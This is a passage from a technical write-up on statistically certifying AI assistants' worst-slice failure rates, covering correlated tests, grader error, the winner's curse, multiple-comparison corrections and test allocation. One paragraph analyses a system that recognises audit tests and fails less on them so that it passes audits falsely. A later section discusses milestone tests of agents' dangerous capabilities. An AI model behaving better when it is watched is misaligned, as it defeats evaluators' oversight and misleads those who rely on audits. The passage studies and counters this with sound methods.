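Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a standard formula from survey research to measure the effect. If each source supplies m tests, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) ρ

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same source. When ρ is 0, the tests are as good as independent. When it is 1, each source is worth a single test.

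Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between samples of 100 problems from 100 templates, but by 9.2 points between samples of 10 versions from each of 10 templates. Intervals calculated without accounting for the grouping were about as wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99 percent to 51 percent.

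The correlation for those templates was about 0.74. If the 40 prompts in the bad slice were four versions each of ten templates with the same correlation, the variance would grow by a factor of 3.22, making the 40 tests equivalent to about 12 independent ones. If none failed, the bound would then be roughly 21 percent instead of 7.2 percent. This conversion is rough because the formula describes variance and does not guarantee an upper bound. A cautious evaluator could count a template as failed if any of its versions failed. Ten templates without a failure would then support a bound of 26 percent, whatever the correlation.

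The effect is often smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.03 within a repository. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

The correlation ρ can't be estimated from results with no failures. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, but these are calculated from differences between the observed scores, so they are zero when there are no failures. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with some failures, these standard errors were too small when the sample was small. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot study or from earlier systems' results on the same tests. On GSM-Symbolic, this restored the coverage of the grouped samples to 93–98 percent for single-attempt scores.

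### Repeated runs of one prompt

Running each prompt several times creates the same problem. Eight prompts with five runs each produce 40 results but only eight independent choices of prompt. If all 40 runs pass, the bound without further assumptions is 31 percent, the same as for eight tests. The bound for 40 tests, 7.2 percent, would apply only if failures occurred at random, regardless of the prompt. The arithmetic errors that Kim and colleagues reported were far from random, recurring whenever a particular value appeared.

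Repeating each question does reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance in a single answer. Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average score by a third, and six answers per question cut it by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises averaging the scores for each question first. Those averages are graded scores, so an evaluator can use them in the betting bound.

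Repeats are more useful when the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used only 1,100 runs to estimate the average result of running 880 programming tasks five times each. They ran every task once and a random 220 of them twice, then used the disagreements between paired runs to judge how much the unseen runs might differ. Their 95 percent intervals were narrower than those from random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent. But those intervals apply only to the 880 tasks, so an evaluator who wants to know how the assistant will handle new prompts from a slice should generally use spare tests on new prompts.

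### Grader error

The bounds also assume that every score is correct. Suppose the grader misses 30 percent of failures and makes no other mistakes. A true failure rate of p is then measured as 0.7p, so the evaluator has to divide the bound by 0.7. After 40 apparent passes, the bound rises from 7.2 to 10.3 percent. False alarms instead raise the measured failure rate. If the grader wrongly fails 5 percent of good answers, even a perfect system is unlikely to pass at a tolerance of 5 percent.

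To make this correction, the evaluator must know the grader's error rate within the slice. People can estimate this rate by rechecking some answers, but a rare slice has few failures to recheck. A grader that works well overall may also do worse in the slice, for instance if the slice is in a language that both the grader and the assistant handle poorly.

Mitra lists known biases of language models that act as graders: a preference for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first in a comparison, and for the grading model's own output. Mitra's software leaves out answers when it cannot read the grader's verdict. This happened only 12 times in one run of 10,000 examples, which hardly matters for the average. But in a slice with 40 tests, leaving out one real failure would lower the bound from 11 percent to about 7.

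### Tests that differ from real use

An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the population from which the tests were drawn. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs with different failure rates and certified a system that could decline to answer when it was unsure. They tolerated a failure rate of up to 10 percent and allowed a 10 percent chance of certifying a system that exceeded it. When tests and later inputs came from the same six groups, none of the 100 trials using the exact bound certified a system above the 10 percent limit. When the tests came from three groups and the later inputs from the other three, 27 trials did.

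Even test prompts that look right may give a wrong failure rate if the system can tell that it is being tested. deVadoss considers a system that fails 6 percent of the time in real use, above the 5 percent tolerance. It passes a 400-test audit 74 percent of the time if it recognises every test and fails 60 percent less often on them, compared with 0.2 percent of the time if it cannot recognise the tests.

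His solution is to take the tests from real traffic. The auditor randomly selects future requests, publishes an encrypted record of the selection, and scores those requests afterwards. The system cannot identify which requests will be scored, and the auditor cannot change the selection after publishing the record. This works only if someone independent can judge the answers once they have been given. His figures come from calculations, not from tests on a real system.

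### Many attempts

A bound on the failure rate concerns one attempt, but a deployed system makes many. With a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure in B independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^B. After n clean tests, the upper bound on that chance is

1 − δ^(B/n)

When the number of future requests equals the number of clean tests, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure is 95 percent. So after 40 clean tests, the evaluator still can't rule out a 95 percent chance of at least one failure in the next 40 requests. Keeping the bound below 1 percent for 100 requests would take about 30,000 clean tests.

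The same number of tests can support a tighter bound when harm requires several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. The evaluator divides the task into milestones and starts the agent several times from a prepared state just before each one. A clean record in these tests means the agent never passed a milestone.

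They take a record with four milestones and ten unsuccessful runs at each, and ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. At 97.5 percent confidence, the answer depends on what happens after a failed attempt:

| After a failed attempt | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| The agent goes back to the beginning | 169 |
| The agent keeps its progress | 10 |

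An attempt is one try at one milestone. With 40 tests and δ = 0.025, the zero-failure formula gives 8.8 percent as the highest chance of passing each milestone that is consistent with the record, if all four are equally hard. An agent that always goes back to the beginning has to pass four milestones in a row, and the probability of doing so from any given start is about 0.00006. Such a run could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1 percent. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, in any positions. Its chance is about 0.8 percent after 10 attempts and 1.2 percent after 11.

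The record comes from tests that Phuong and colleagues ran on two early Gemini models in 2024. The conclusion about deployment assumes that the agent never has a better chance at a milestone than it had from the prepared state, whatever it has already tried. The tests do not check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its mistakes would violate it.

A hidden common cause would also violate this assumption. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent can pass both in the 1 percent of deployments that have a certain weakness, but neither in the rest. Tests that start each milestone from a freshly prepared state would measure a 1 percent chance of passing it. An agent that keeps its progress would complete the task in two attempts in 1 of every 100 deployments, rather than the 1 in 10,000 expected if the chances were independent.

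## From one slice to the worst of a fixed list

An evaluator with results for every slice will probably look first at the slice with the highest observed failure rate. That rate is a poor estimate of the worst-slice failure rate, because which slice looks worst depends partly on chance.

Suppose the evaluator gives each of the 20 slices 100 of the 2,000 tests, and the assistant truly fails 2 percent of the time in every slice. Any one slice has about a 5.1 percent chance of showing 5 or more failures. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

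1 − (1 − 0.051)^20 ≈ 0.65

On average, the highest of the 20 observed rates is about 5 percent, two and a half times the true rate. An evaluator who mistook that observed rate for the slice's true rate would look for a fault in a slice that is no worse than the others.

The opposite error is also common with few tests. If a slice has a true failure rate of 10 percent and only 20 tests, the assistant passes all of them with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The slice with the highest true failure rate on the list may therefore show no failures.

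### The winner's curse

Economists and statisticians call the first of these errors the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) explains that people are more likely to pick an option as the best when they have overestimated it. For an evaluator, the "winner" is the slice with the highest observed failure rate. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) notes that league tables overstate the units at the top and also understate those at the bottom.

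The bias can be large in real data. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted people's answers to a survey question about AI. Their method gave each person a set of possible answers that was supposed to contain the true one 90 percent of the time. They measured how often it did in 12 subgroups defined by race and education, and repeated the process on 100 random splits of the data. Within a single split, the rates for the best and worst subgroups differed by 13.5 percentage points on average. When Rafe and Das first averaged each subgroup's rate over all the splits, the difference was 5.6 points.

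Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The bias grew with the number of groups, because each group had fewer people. A model's performance could therefore seem to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true differences were the same.

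Their remedy uses the variance of the group rates. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

so an evaluator can estimate the last term and subtract it. In the example with 20 equal slices, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves an estimate centred on zero, which is correct.

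Estimating the uncertainty of the corrected figure requires a second correction. Bootstrapping, a common way to measure uncertainty, draws new samples at random from the existing tests. Each redraw adds chance variation to what was already there, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. In their test on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, with real differences between the groups, the 95 percent intervals contained the true variance 15 percent of the time with no correction, 68 percent with one and 95 percent with both. On census data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how often a model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

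This is a good way to measure how much slices differ overall, but it can't show how bad the worst one is. In the running example, the slices' true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. Ten slices that never failed and ten that failed 8.3 percent of the time would have the same standard deviation.

### Correcting the estimate for the winner

Andrews and colleagues correct the estimate for the winning option itself. One of their examples is JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. At the San Jose site, the programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years. A later study tried to copy that programme at 12 other sites and found no gain. In simulations based on the trial, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals for the winning site contained its true effect only about 80 percent of the time.

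They compare three corrections:

- The conditional method takes into account that the winner's result had to beat the runner-up's. If it won narrowly, the interval can be very long. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, notes that it can even be infinite.
- The projection method computes intervals wide enough to cover all the options at once and reports the winner's.
- The hybrid method applies the conditional method within a slightly wider projection interval, which limits its length. Andrews and colleagues recommend it for most purposes.

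The conditional and hybrid corrections changed almost nothing for San Jose because the site was far ahead of the others, so the winner's curse could not explain why the later study failed. The corrections mattered more when Andrews and colleagues used estimates of children's later incomes to choose neighbourhoods in 50 American areas. The hybrid method reduced the estimated advantage of the chosen neighbourhoods from 12.25 percentile points to 10.27 and widened the average interval from 1.13 points to 3.58. The conditional method reduced the advantage to 8.19 points and widened the average interval to 21.46. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) presents a later method that focuses on the winner and its close rivals, so an obvious winner needs little correction.

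An evaluator could also use half the tests to pick the worst-looking slice and the other half to measure it. This removes the bias, but picking with less data leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting the data cut the average true effect at the chosen site by more than a quarter.

All these methods estimate the true failure rate of the slice that *looked* worst. Andrews and colleagues point out that estimating the truly best option is a different problem, and the same applies to the truly worst slice. If the worst slice had 20 tests and no failures, an accurate estimate for another slice would not reveal its high failure rate. An upper bound on the worst-looking slice's rate is therefore not necessarily an upper bound on R_max. The methods also assume that the estimates are roughly normal, which is a bad assumption for rare failures in small samples.

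### The largest bound

There is a much simpler way to bound R_max. The evaluator computes the ordinary 95 percent upper bound for every slice and reports the largest. The argument has five steps:

1. The evaluator fixes the list of slices before seeing any results.
2. One slice on the list, s*, therefore has the highest true failure rate. Nobody knows which one it is, but the test results cannot change it. (If several slices tie, s* can be any of them.)
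3. The ordinary bound for s*, computed from that slice's own tests, is at or above its true failure rate with probability at least 95 percent.
4. The largest of all the bounds is at least as large as the bound for s*.
5. The largest bound is therefore at or above R_max with probability at least 95 percent.

If U_s is the upper bound for slice s, then

P(max U_s ≥ R_max) ≥ P(U_s* ≥ R_s*) ≥ 1 − δ

The number of slices does not appear in this formula, so the bound needs no correction for it. Unlike with the worst observed rate, the evaluator is not trying to pick out the worst slice. The reported bound can be too low only if the bound for s* is too low, and adding more slices to the list can't make that more likely. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the same reason for not adjusting the error rate when every test has to succeed: the researcher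 has only one opportunity to make the error.

In the running example, 8 failures in 40 tests give the bad slice a bound of 33.2 percent. The other slices have about 103 prompts each, and one with a single failure has a bound of 4.5 percent. The evaluator therefore reports that no slice fails more than 33.2 percent of the time. A report made this way is wrong only if the assistant fails 3 or fewer of the bad slice's 40 prompts, which happens 2.8 percent of the time.

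The largest bound often comes from a slice with few tests rather than one with many failures. The bound is 13.9 percent after 20 tests with no failures, compared with 10.2 percent after 100 tests with 5 failures. The method thus protects against a bad slice that passes all its tests by chance. A slice with no tests has a bound of 100 percent.

The argument also works when slices overlap or their results are related in some other way, because step 3 concerns only one slice.

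The evaluator certifies the system if the largest bound is no higher than the tolerance, or equivalently if every slice passes its own test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The system is unacceptable if any slice is bad (a union), so the evaluator has to rule that out for each slice. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) credits the principle to Berger (1982) and Berger and Hsu (1996), and warns that the test can have low power.

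*When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a paper on AI in surgery, shows that one slice with too few tests is enough to block certification. At a tolerance of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, every slice needs at least 29 tests without a failure. If one slice had only 20 tests, the evaluator could not certify the system, even if it passed every test in every slice.

### Claims that need a correction

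The largest bound supports a single claim about the whole list. In the example, the evaluator can say that no slice fails more than 33.2 percent of the time, but may also want to say that one good slice fails at most 4.5 percent. If the evaluator makes 20 such claims at 95 percent confidence, up to one will be wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right can be as low as 0.95^20, or 36 percent.

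To make all the bounds hold at once, the evaluator can use the union bound. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With K slices, the evaluator allows each bound an error probability of δ/K, so the total is at most

K × δ/K = δ

This is the Bonferroni correction, which does not require the slices to be independent. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) applies the correction to exact binomial bounds when choosing among many thresholds in a privacy test, and stresses that the list of thresholds must be fixed independently of the data.

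With 20 slices and δ = 0.05, each bound needs a confidence level of 99.75 percent. The next table shows the effect for a slice with 100 tests.

| Failures in 100 tests | Ordinary 95% bound | Simultaneous bound for 20 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 14.4% |

A slice without failures needs about twice as many tests to reach the same bound when the allowed error probability is 0.0025 instead of 0.05, because 0.0025 is the square of 0.05. Certifying one slice at a tolerance of 5 percent then takes 117 tests without a failure instead of 59.

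The correction can loosen bounds more when an evaluator makes many claims. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on AI recommendations in medicine, issues a separate certificate for each patient subgroup that passes. The system made no errors in one subgroup of 42 cases, but the correction reduced the permitted error probability for that test to about 0.00004. This raised the upper bound on the subgroup's error rate to 21.6 percent, from 6.9 percent at ordinary 95 percent confidence.

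Some researchers avoid the correction by making no joint claim. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each group and explains that it therefore needs no Bonferroni correction. This is legitimate as long as readers don't interpret the separate guarantees as a joint one.

The evaluator also needs a correction when looking for a bad slice to flag, because a mistake in any slice then makes the conclusion wrong, and every extra slice adds a chance of error. For the 20 slices that all truly fail 2 percent of the time, an uncorrected test at the 5 percent level flags any slice with 6 or more failures in 100 as worse than 2 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 27 percent. Testing each slice at level δ/K instead raises the threshold to 8 failures and lowers that chance to 1.8 percent.

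In the running example, 8 failures in 40 tests would show that the bad slice fails more than 10 percent of the time if the evaluator had chosen to test only that slice. After searching through 20 slices, the evaluator can conclude only that the bad slice fails more than about 6 percent of the time.

R_max is at least as high as any slice's failure rate, so an evaluator who already suspects one slice can use a lower bound for that slice as a lower bound for R_max, without searching the other slices. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which is about checking the labels in data sets, uses this fact to study the three worst of ten image classes. Its upper bound on their average risk uses all 120 possible sets of three classes, but its lower bound uses only the three classes predicted to be worst.

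*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) flags a group of patients only if two conditions both hold, so it does not correct for running two tests within each group. It does correct for the number of groups, because it could wrongly flag any of them. Instead of Bonferroni, it uses a step-down method that resamples patients 2,000 times to estimate how the results for overlapping groups vary together. Bonferroni ignores these relationships, so it is safe but sometimes stricter than necessary. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) finds Bonferroni too conservative for a long list of similar thresholds.

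### Slices chosen after the results

The argument for the largest bound does not hold if the evaluator chooses the slices after seeing the results. If an assistant fails half the time on every kind of prompt, the evaluator could easily collect 14 passes from 2,000 tests, call them a slice and report a bound of 19.3 percent. That bound would be worthless even though the formula is correct, because the test results determined which prompts belonged to the slice.

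The same mistake can look more innocent when an evaluator has a proper list of slices but reports only those with no failures. Suppose there are 20 slices, each with 100 tests and a true failure rate of 3 percent. The chance that at least one slice shows no failures is 62 percent. The ordinary upper bound for such a slice would be 2.95 percent, which is below the true rate.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) covers a version of this problem. It considers categories that never appeared in a sample and bounds the highest true probability among them. Treating "a failure in slice s" as a category gives the highest true failure rate among the slices with no observed failures. A Bonferroni correction changes the rule of three from ln(1/δ)/n to

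ln(K/δ) / n

With K = 20, δ = 0.05 and 100 tests, the bound is 6.0 percent rather than 3.0. K must be the number of slices on the original list, including those with failures, because any slice could have passed all its tests.

Dropping a troublesome slice from the list or merging it with a better one causes the same problem. A correction can account for this only if it covers every list the evaluator might have ended up with, and there may be too many to count.

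### When many slices are alike

The largest bound can be much too high when many slices have similar failure rates. Among the 20 slices from earlier, which each fail 2 percent of the time and have 100 tests, the highest number of failures is usually between 4 and 6, so the largest bound is usually between 9 and 11.5 percent. It can never be too low here, because even a slice with no failures has a bound of 3.0 percent, above the true rate of 2 percent. The evaluator therefore gets 100 percent confidence instead of the 95 percent requested, but the bound is very loose. It is far less loose when one slice is much worse than the rest, as in the running example.

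Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study how wasteful the intersection-union test can be. Their auditor checks a vendor's claim that a system can meet a standard under at least one setting from a fixed menu, for example by answering at least 90 percent of inputs with an error rate of at most 10 percent. To refute the claim, the auditor has to show that every setting fails, just as an evaluator has to show that every slice passes. If the claim is true, at least one setting meets the standard. The auditor can wrongly reject the claim only by wrongly concluding that this setting fails, so the test needs no correction for the number of settings.

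Having more settings to choose from still makes false claims harder to refute. In some of the cases studied with k groups of inputs, the intersection-union test needs a number of tests proportional to k, while the best possible test needs a number proportional to √k. The intersection-union test cannot reject the claim if any setting appears to meet the standard in the data. With many settings, one is likely to look good by chance, which is the winner's curse again.

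The largest bound has a similar limitation, because it is never lower than the worst observed failure rate. A test that combined weak evidence from many slices might do better when the slices are alike, although those theorems do not cover that case directly. Such a test might also certify a system when one slice's observed failure rate is above the tolerance, which would be hard to explain to a regulator. Cieślak and Czyżewski also prove that, in some cases where error rates differ between groups in unknown ways, no valid test does much better than the intersection-union test.

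Using a lower confidence level for each slice makes the strict combined test easier to pass, but it also raises the chance of certifying an unacceptable system. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* mentions lowering the confidence level as a possible response to low power. Suppose one slice is just above the tolerance and all the others are almost perfect. The system's chance of passing is then almost the same as that one slice's, so testing each slice at 80 percent confidence could certify the system close to 20 percent of the time.

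### Failing to find harm

Developers often want to know whether a new version has made any slice worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two ways to decide whether to release the new version. A developer can release it unless a test shows that some slice has become worse by more than the tolerance, or release it only if the tests show that no slice has become worse by that much, and otherwise keep the old version.

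Under the first rule, too little data makes release easier. With no tests at all, the developer would find no harm and release every update. Under the second rule, an intersection-union test, the developer keeps the old version when there is too little data.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly too harmful in one slice. Each test compared the two versions on the same input, and the score rose or fell by 0.2. The developer would tolerate an average drop of up to 0.02 in any slice. The true average fell by 0.022 in the harmed slice and rose by 0.08 in every other slice. They ran 20,000 trials with 512 tests per slice. The table shows how often the developer released the harmful update.

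| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed drop within tolerance in every slice | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice certified at δ = 0.05 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Every slice certified at δ/K | 2.9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The rule based on detecting harm gets worse with more slices because it uses a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms, which would cause good updates to be rejected. With 32 slices, the developer needs much stronger evidence to conclude that an update harms any one of them, so bad updates become easier to release.

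The 99.7 percent figure is for an update only just over the limit, so it would be lower for a more harmful one. But larger harms can also get through when tests are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if an update's true drop is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, a developer looking for harm would release the update 56 percent of the time, while one who required certification would release it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

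The running example gives a similar result. Suppose the tolerance is 10 percent and the evaluator accepts the assistant unless a corrected test flags some slice. With 40 tests in the bad slice, the assistant must fail at least 11 for the slice to be flagged. It fails about 8 on average, so the evaluator would miss the bad slice 84 percent of the time. If the rule required certification instead, the evaluator would almost never accept the assistant, because it would have to pass all 40 tests.

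The last row of the table shows certification with an unnecessary correction, δ/K, which makes false releases even rarer but also blocks good updates. When Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that improved all 32 slices by 0.01, it passed the plain intersection-union test 24 percent of the time and almost never passed with the correction. Even without the correction, fewer good updates pass as the number of slices grows.

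### Choosing among several models

The intersection-union test needs no correction for the number of slices, but it does need one for the number of models tested. If a developer tests many candidates on the same data and releases any that pass, each bad candidate adds to the chance of releasing a bad model.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly more harmful than the tolerance allowed. Without a correction, the developer released a harmful model 97.5 percent of the time. Testing each candidate at δ/100 reduced this to 3.0 percent. The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent. Real candidates are often close variants that tend to pass or fail together, so the rate without a correction would usually be lower than 97.5 percent. The correction works whether or not the results are independent.

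With J candidates and K slices, the developer divides δ by J, not by J × K. For example, with five versions of the assistant, 20 slices and a tolerance of 5 percent, each slice needs at least 90 clean tests at δ/5. Dividing δ by 100 instead would raise that to 149 for no benefit.

The developer can avoid even the smaller correction in two ways. One is to choose a single candidate using separate development data and then test only that one. The other is to fix an order in advance, test the candidates one by one at the full δ, and stop at the first that fails. With a fixed order, a false certificate requires the first bad candidate to pass, which has probability at most δ. However, one unlucky failure early on rules out every later candidate.

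None of these methods allows a developer to repair a model after it fails and test it again on the same data. The repaired model depends on the test results, so it was not one of the fixed candidates. Zhang and colleagues end the attempt after a failure and require new data or a design intended from the start for repeated testing. A rule that allows each new version to be up to 2 points worse than the last could also allow a slice to become 20 points worse over ten updates. Comparing every version with one fixed reference would prevent this.

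Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on real data, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each digit was a slice, and the tolerance was a drop of 3 percentage points in accuracy. In five runs they continued training on only the digits 0 to 4, which damaged performance on the others. In another five they continued training on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 percent. In each run they then blended the old and new networks to create candidates and tested one. None of the ten passed, so the method kept the old network every time.

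The candidates failed because the tests had too little power. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images. With 36 images and Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhang and colleagues used, a candidate needed an observed improvement of about 38 percentage points on every digit to pass. That was impossible because the old network was already more than 90 percent accurate on many digits. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

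A better bound would help a lot, but not enough to certify anything with 36 images. A digit's accuracy can't fall by more than the share of images that the old network gets right and the new one gets wrong. Even with no such images among the 36, the exact upper bound on that share would be 8 percent. Lowering it to 3 percent would take 99 images per digit with no new errors. For an evaluator with 20 slices, the same standard would take 1,980 tests, almost all of the budget of 2,000.

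## How finely to slice under a fixed budget

When the budget is fixed, every slice an evaluator adds to the list leaves fewer tests for the others. Suppose the evaluator splits N tests equally over K slices and the system passes them all. Each slice has N/K tests, so the rule of three, with ln(1/δ) in place of 3, gives each one an upper bound of about

K ln(1/δ) / N

The bound grows in proportion to K but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so adding slices raises it much more than increasing the confidence level does. The table gives the exact bounds for 2,000 tests without a failure.

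| Slices | Tests per slice | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99% | Simultaneous bounds at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.23% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% | 31.6% |

The evaluator needs only the third column to certify the whole list at 95 percent confidence, because that claim requires no correction for the number of slices. An evaluator who wants to make a separate claim about every slice needs the last column, which includes the Bonferroni correction. With 20 slices, the correction raises the bound exactly as much as doubling the list to 40 slices would.

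### Room for a few failures

An assistant that fails 1 percent of the time in every slice has about a 2 in a billion chance of passing all 2,000 tests, however the evaluator divides them among slices. A realistic plan therefore has to allow some failures in each slice, and a long list of slices then becomes a problem even for a good system.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 percent and the assistant truly fails 2 percent of the time in every slice. With 2,000 tests at 95 percent confidence, its chance of passing depends heavily on the length of the list:

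| Slices | Tests per slice | Failures allowed in each | Chance that one slice passes | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 12 | over 99.9% | over 99% |
| 20 | 100 | 4 | 94.9% | 35% |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 73.6% | under 0.001% |

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of tests that is enough for every slice to pass with probability 1 − β. With δ for the permitted chance of a false certificate, it is

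n_s ≥ W_s² / (2γ_s²) × (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(K/β))²

- W_s is the width of the range that a single score can take. It is 1 for a 0-or-1 loss and up to 2 for the difference between two versions' losses, which is the case they study.
- γ_s is the margin, the distance between the slice's true failure rate and the tolerance. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tests.
- The term with δ protects against certifying a bad system, and K does not appear in it.
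- The term with β protects a good system against bad luck. Because one unlucky slice is enough to block the certificate, the formula divides β among the K slices.

In the example above, the margin is 8 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the formula gives 703 tests for a single slice, 1,175 for each of 20 slices and 1,394 for each of 100. Going from 1 slice to 100 nearly doubles the number of tests per slice, but raises the total from 703 to 139,400.

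These figures are much too high for rare failures because the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Zhang and colleagues call the formula sufficient and potentially conservative. With the exact bound, one slice needs 61 tests and each of 20 slices needs 116, with up to 6 failures allowed. A budget of 2,000 is therefore enough for 17 slices but not for 20, which would get only 100 tests each. Adding the missing 16 tests per slice allows two more failures in each, which raises the chance that all 20 slices pass from 35 to about 83 percent.

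### Slices that are too coarse

Merging slices makes the bounds tighter, but it can also bury the failures the evaluator is looking for. If a bad kind of input has share w and failure rate p_G, and the evaluator puts it in a slice of share v whose other inputs fail at rate p_0, the merged slice fails at the rate

p_0 + (w/v)(p_G − p_0)

The masking calculation for the pooled rate also applies inside one slice. The next table shows the effect of merging the running example's bad slice, which fails 20 percent of the time, with inputs that fail 1 percent of the time. The evaluator draws 2,000 prompts at random and has a tolerance of 10 percent.

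| Share of the slice that holds the bad inputs | Its failure rate | Expected tests | Chance of certifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (not merged) | 20% | 40 | about 0.01% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 200 | about 83% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 400 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The merged slice would exceed the 10 percent tolerance only if the bad inputs made up at least 47 percent of it.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) shows this kind of dilution in real medical data. It tests a system that decides which intensive-care alarms staff can safely ignore, with a guaranteed limit on its overall risk of error. When the limit was 5 percent, the overall risk stayed below it in all three runs, but the error rate was 7.5 percent (16 of 213) for recordings without a usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9 percent for complete recordings. The recordings without a usable pulse signal made up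 about 6 percent of the evaluations. The counts are small, and some of the same events recur in several runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The data set did not identify the hospital, patient or equipment manufacturer, so the researchers could not check whether the risk was even higher for some of those.

Adding slices doesn't help if failures are spread evenly across them. If the bad inputs made up 2 percent of the traffic in every language, an evaluator could split the traffic into 100 languages and find the same failure rate of 1.38 percent in each. The evaluator needs slices where failures are likely to be concentrated, and a few of these can reveal more than many slices chosen without regard to where failures occur.

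### Dividing the tests between slices

So far the tests have been either split equally among slices or sampled at random from traffic. Random sampling gives each slice tests roughly in proportion to its share of traffic (fixing those numbers in advance is called proportional allocation). This wastes many tests on common slices if the aim is to certify a rare one, because getting n tests from a slice with share w takes about n/w tests in total.

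If a slice needs 312 tests, as in deVadoss's calculation, the evaluator would need 1,560 tests in total when the slice makes up 20 percent of them, and 31,200 when it makes up 1 percent. The number of tests that fall in the slice varies, so 31,200 would yield 312 only on average. To be 95 percent sure of getting 312 from the 1 percent slice, the evaluator would need about 34,000.

Stratified sampling avoids most of this problem. In the running example, the evaluator could run 100 tests on each of the 20 slices. The bad slice would otherwise get about 40. With the extra tests, the chance of flagging it as worse than 10 percent, after a Bonferroni correction, would rise from 16 to 54 percent.

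But to find those 100 prompts in a slice with 2 percent of traffic, the evaluator has to look through about 5,000. This takes little work if software can recognise the slice, as it often can for a language, because only the selected prompts then need scoring. A radiologist who has to examine every image to decide whether a fracture is subtle will need much longer. The evaluator can instead write new prompts for the slice, but the bound then applies to prompts like those, which may be easier or harder than the ones users send.

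Equal allocation also changes the meaning of the plain average. The assistant in the example would fail about 39 of the 2,000 tests, or 1.95 percent, because the bad slice now supplies 5 percent of the tests instead of 2. To estimate the pooled failure rate, the evaluator has to weight each slice's observed rate by its share of traffic:

w_1 x_1/n_1 + w_2 x_2/n_2 + … + w_K x_K/n_K

This brings the expected value back to 1.38 percent, provided the shares are right.

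### Neyman allocation

A third plan, Neyman allocation, gives the most precise estimate of the pooled rate for a fixed number of tests. The variance of the reweighted estimate is the sum of

w_s² σ_s² / n_s

over all slices, where σ_s is the standard deviation of the scores in slice s. For 0-or-1 scores, σ_s is the square root of R_s(1 − R_s). One more test in slice s reduces the variance by

w_s² σ_s² / (n_s(n_s + 1))

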